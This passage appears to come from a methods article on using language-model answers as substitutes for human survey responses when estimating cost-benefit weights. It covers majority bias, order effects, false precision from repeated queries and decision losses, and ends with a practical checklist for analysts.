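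A model that always gives the majority's answer can distort the weights when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people value a unit of benefit at three units of cost and the other 40% value it at half a unit. If both groups respond to cost in the same way, their combined answers give a weight of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, as in the original formula. The model gives a weight of 3, which is the majority's weight rather than the average.

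The number a planner needs depends on the decision. In a referendum on an option that costs 2.5 per unit of benefit, the 60% would win if everyone voted according to their own weight. A cost-benefit analysis that adds up everyone's gains and losses would use the average weight of 2, so the option wouldn't be worth its cost.

A division like this can also stop random answers from cancelling. If the 60% group guesses half the time and the other group never does, the benefit coefficient is 0.11 and the cost coefficient 0.07. The combined weight falls from 2 to 1.57 because the careful group has more influence on the result. Human reference weights can have this error too. Clayton and colleagues' correction works only if wrong answers are unrelated to people's preferences. They found no link between errors and profiles in realistic experiments, but they warn that an adversary who could choose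 which 15% of answers were wrong could produce almost any bias.

**False precision.** A standard error shows how much an estimate would vary if the same respondent answered again. It doesn't show how far that respondent is from the public. For a model, the two parts of the error combine as follows:

typical error² = (model's weight − people's weight)² + standard error²

Suppose the model's weight is 3, the human weight is 2, and 1,000 answers give a standard error of 0.6. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2 and includes the human weight. With 100,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the interval runs from 2.88 to 3.12. The root-mean-square error falls only from 1.17 to 1.00, but the interval now excludes the human weight.

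Repeating a question adds especially little information. If answers to the same question correlate at ρ, then n repeats are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) answers to different questions when estimating an average. GPT-5.4's direct answers to repeated life-story pairs correlated at 0.83, so asking about one pair 100 times is worth about 1.2 answers about different pairs. Repeats would add even less for the model in *JEV versus LLMs*, which picked the same winner in 98.6% of repeated requests.

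Models can look more precise than people even without repeats. Abdel Haq and colleagues compared equal numbers of choices from people and GPT-5.4, and the model's standard errors were smaller on every attribute. On longevity, for example, the standard error was 0.04 for the model's direct answers and 0.06 for people, in the same units. They attribute the difference to less noise and the absence of disagreement between respondents. Disagreement is part of what a survey of the public should measure, so its absence is no reason to trust the model's estimate more.

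Reusens and colleagues explicitly treat each model, with its settings and prompt, as a single decision-maker and estimate only that decision-maker's preferences. A standard error calculated this way does not measure how much the result would change with another model, another prompt or a sample of people.

### When a wrong weight leads to a wrong decision

A planner who uses the weight to accept or reject an option only needs to know whether a unit of benefit is worth more than it costs. The table applies each weight to options that cost 1.5, 2.5 and 4 per unit of benefit, assuming the correct weight is 2.

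| Source of the weight | Weight | Cost of 1.5 | Cost of 2.5 | Cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Random answers, or constant order effect with balanced order | 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Better option always first | 5.33 | accept | accept (wrong) | accept (wrong) |
| Stronger order effect on benefit | 1 | reject (wrong) | reject | reject |
| Larger group only | 3 | accept | accept (wrong) | reject |

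The decision is wrong only when the option's cost per unit of benefit lies between the true weight and the estimated one. The loss per unit of benefit is the difference between the true weight and that cost. With a true weight of 2, accepting the option that costs 4 loses 2, while rejecting the one that costs 1.5 loses 0.5. This loss cannot exceed the error in the weight, so a small error can cause only a small loss, even near a switching weight such as the emergency department's 0.6583.

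An analyst can also calculate how uneven the order effect would have to be to make a decision wrong. Suppose the estimated weight is 2 and the option costs 1.5. Accepting the option would be wrong only if the true weight were below 1.5. If order decides 20% of the answers on benefit, it would have to decide more than 40% of those on cost for the true weight to be that low, because 2 × (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.2) = 1.5. Comparing the two orders for each attribute would show whether the effect is that uneven.

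These results lead to the following checklist:

1. **Find the switching weights before asking any questions.** If one option is best at every plausible weight, the planner doesn't need an estimate.
2. **Show every pair in both orders equally often,** and include an order term in a logit model. Repeat some pairs in the same order to tell guessing from position bias.
3. **Ask about pairs that trade one attribute for the other,** on both sides of the expected break-even point and of any switching weight.
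4. **Measure the gap between the two orders separately for each attribute.** If the gaps differ, estimate the weight from the break-even point instead of the ratio of coefficients.
5. **Compare all pairs within a set of options equally often and calculate the cyclic part.** If it is large, see how much the weight changes when some pairs are left out.
6. **Reword the questions,** especially where one attribute has a longer description than another.
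7. **Ask people a random sample of the same questions** and compare their weight with the model's. If people disagree, decide whether the policy calls for the average weight or the majority's choice.
8. **Report a range that covers different models, wordings and the human comparison,** not just the standard error from repeated queries.
9. **Check whether a switching weight falls inside that range.** If it does, the model's answers can't settle the decision, and more queries to the same model won't help.
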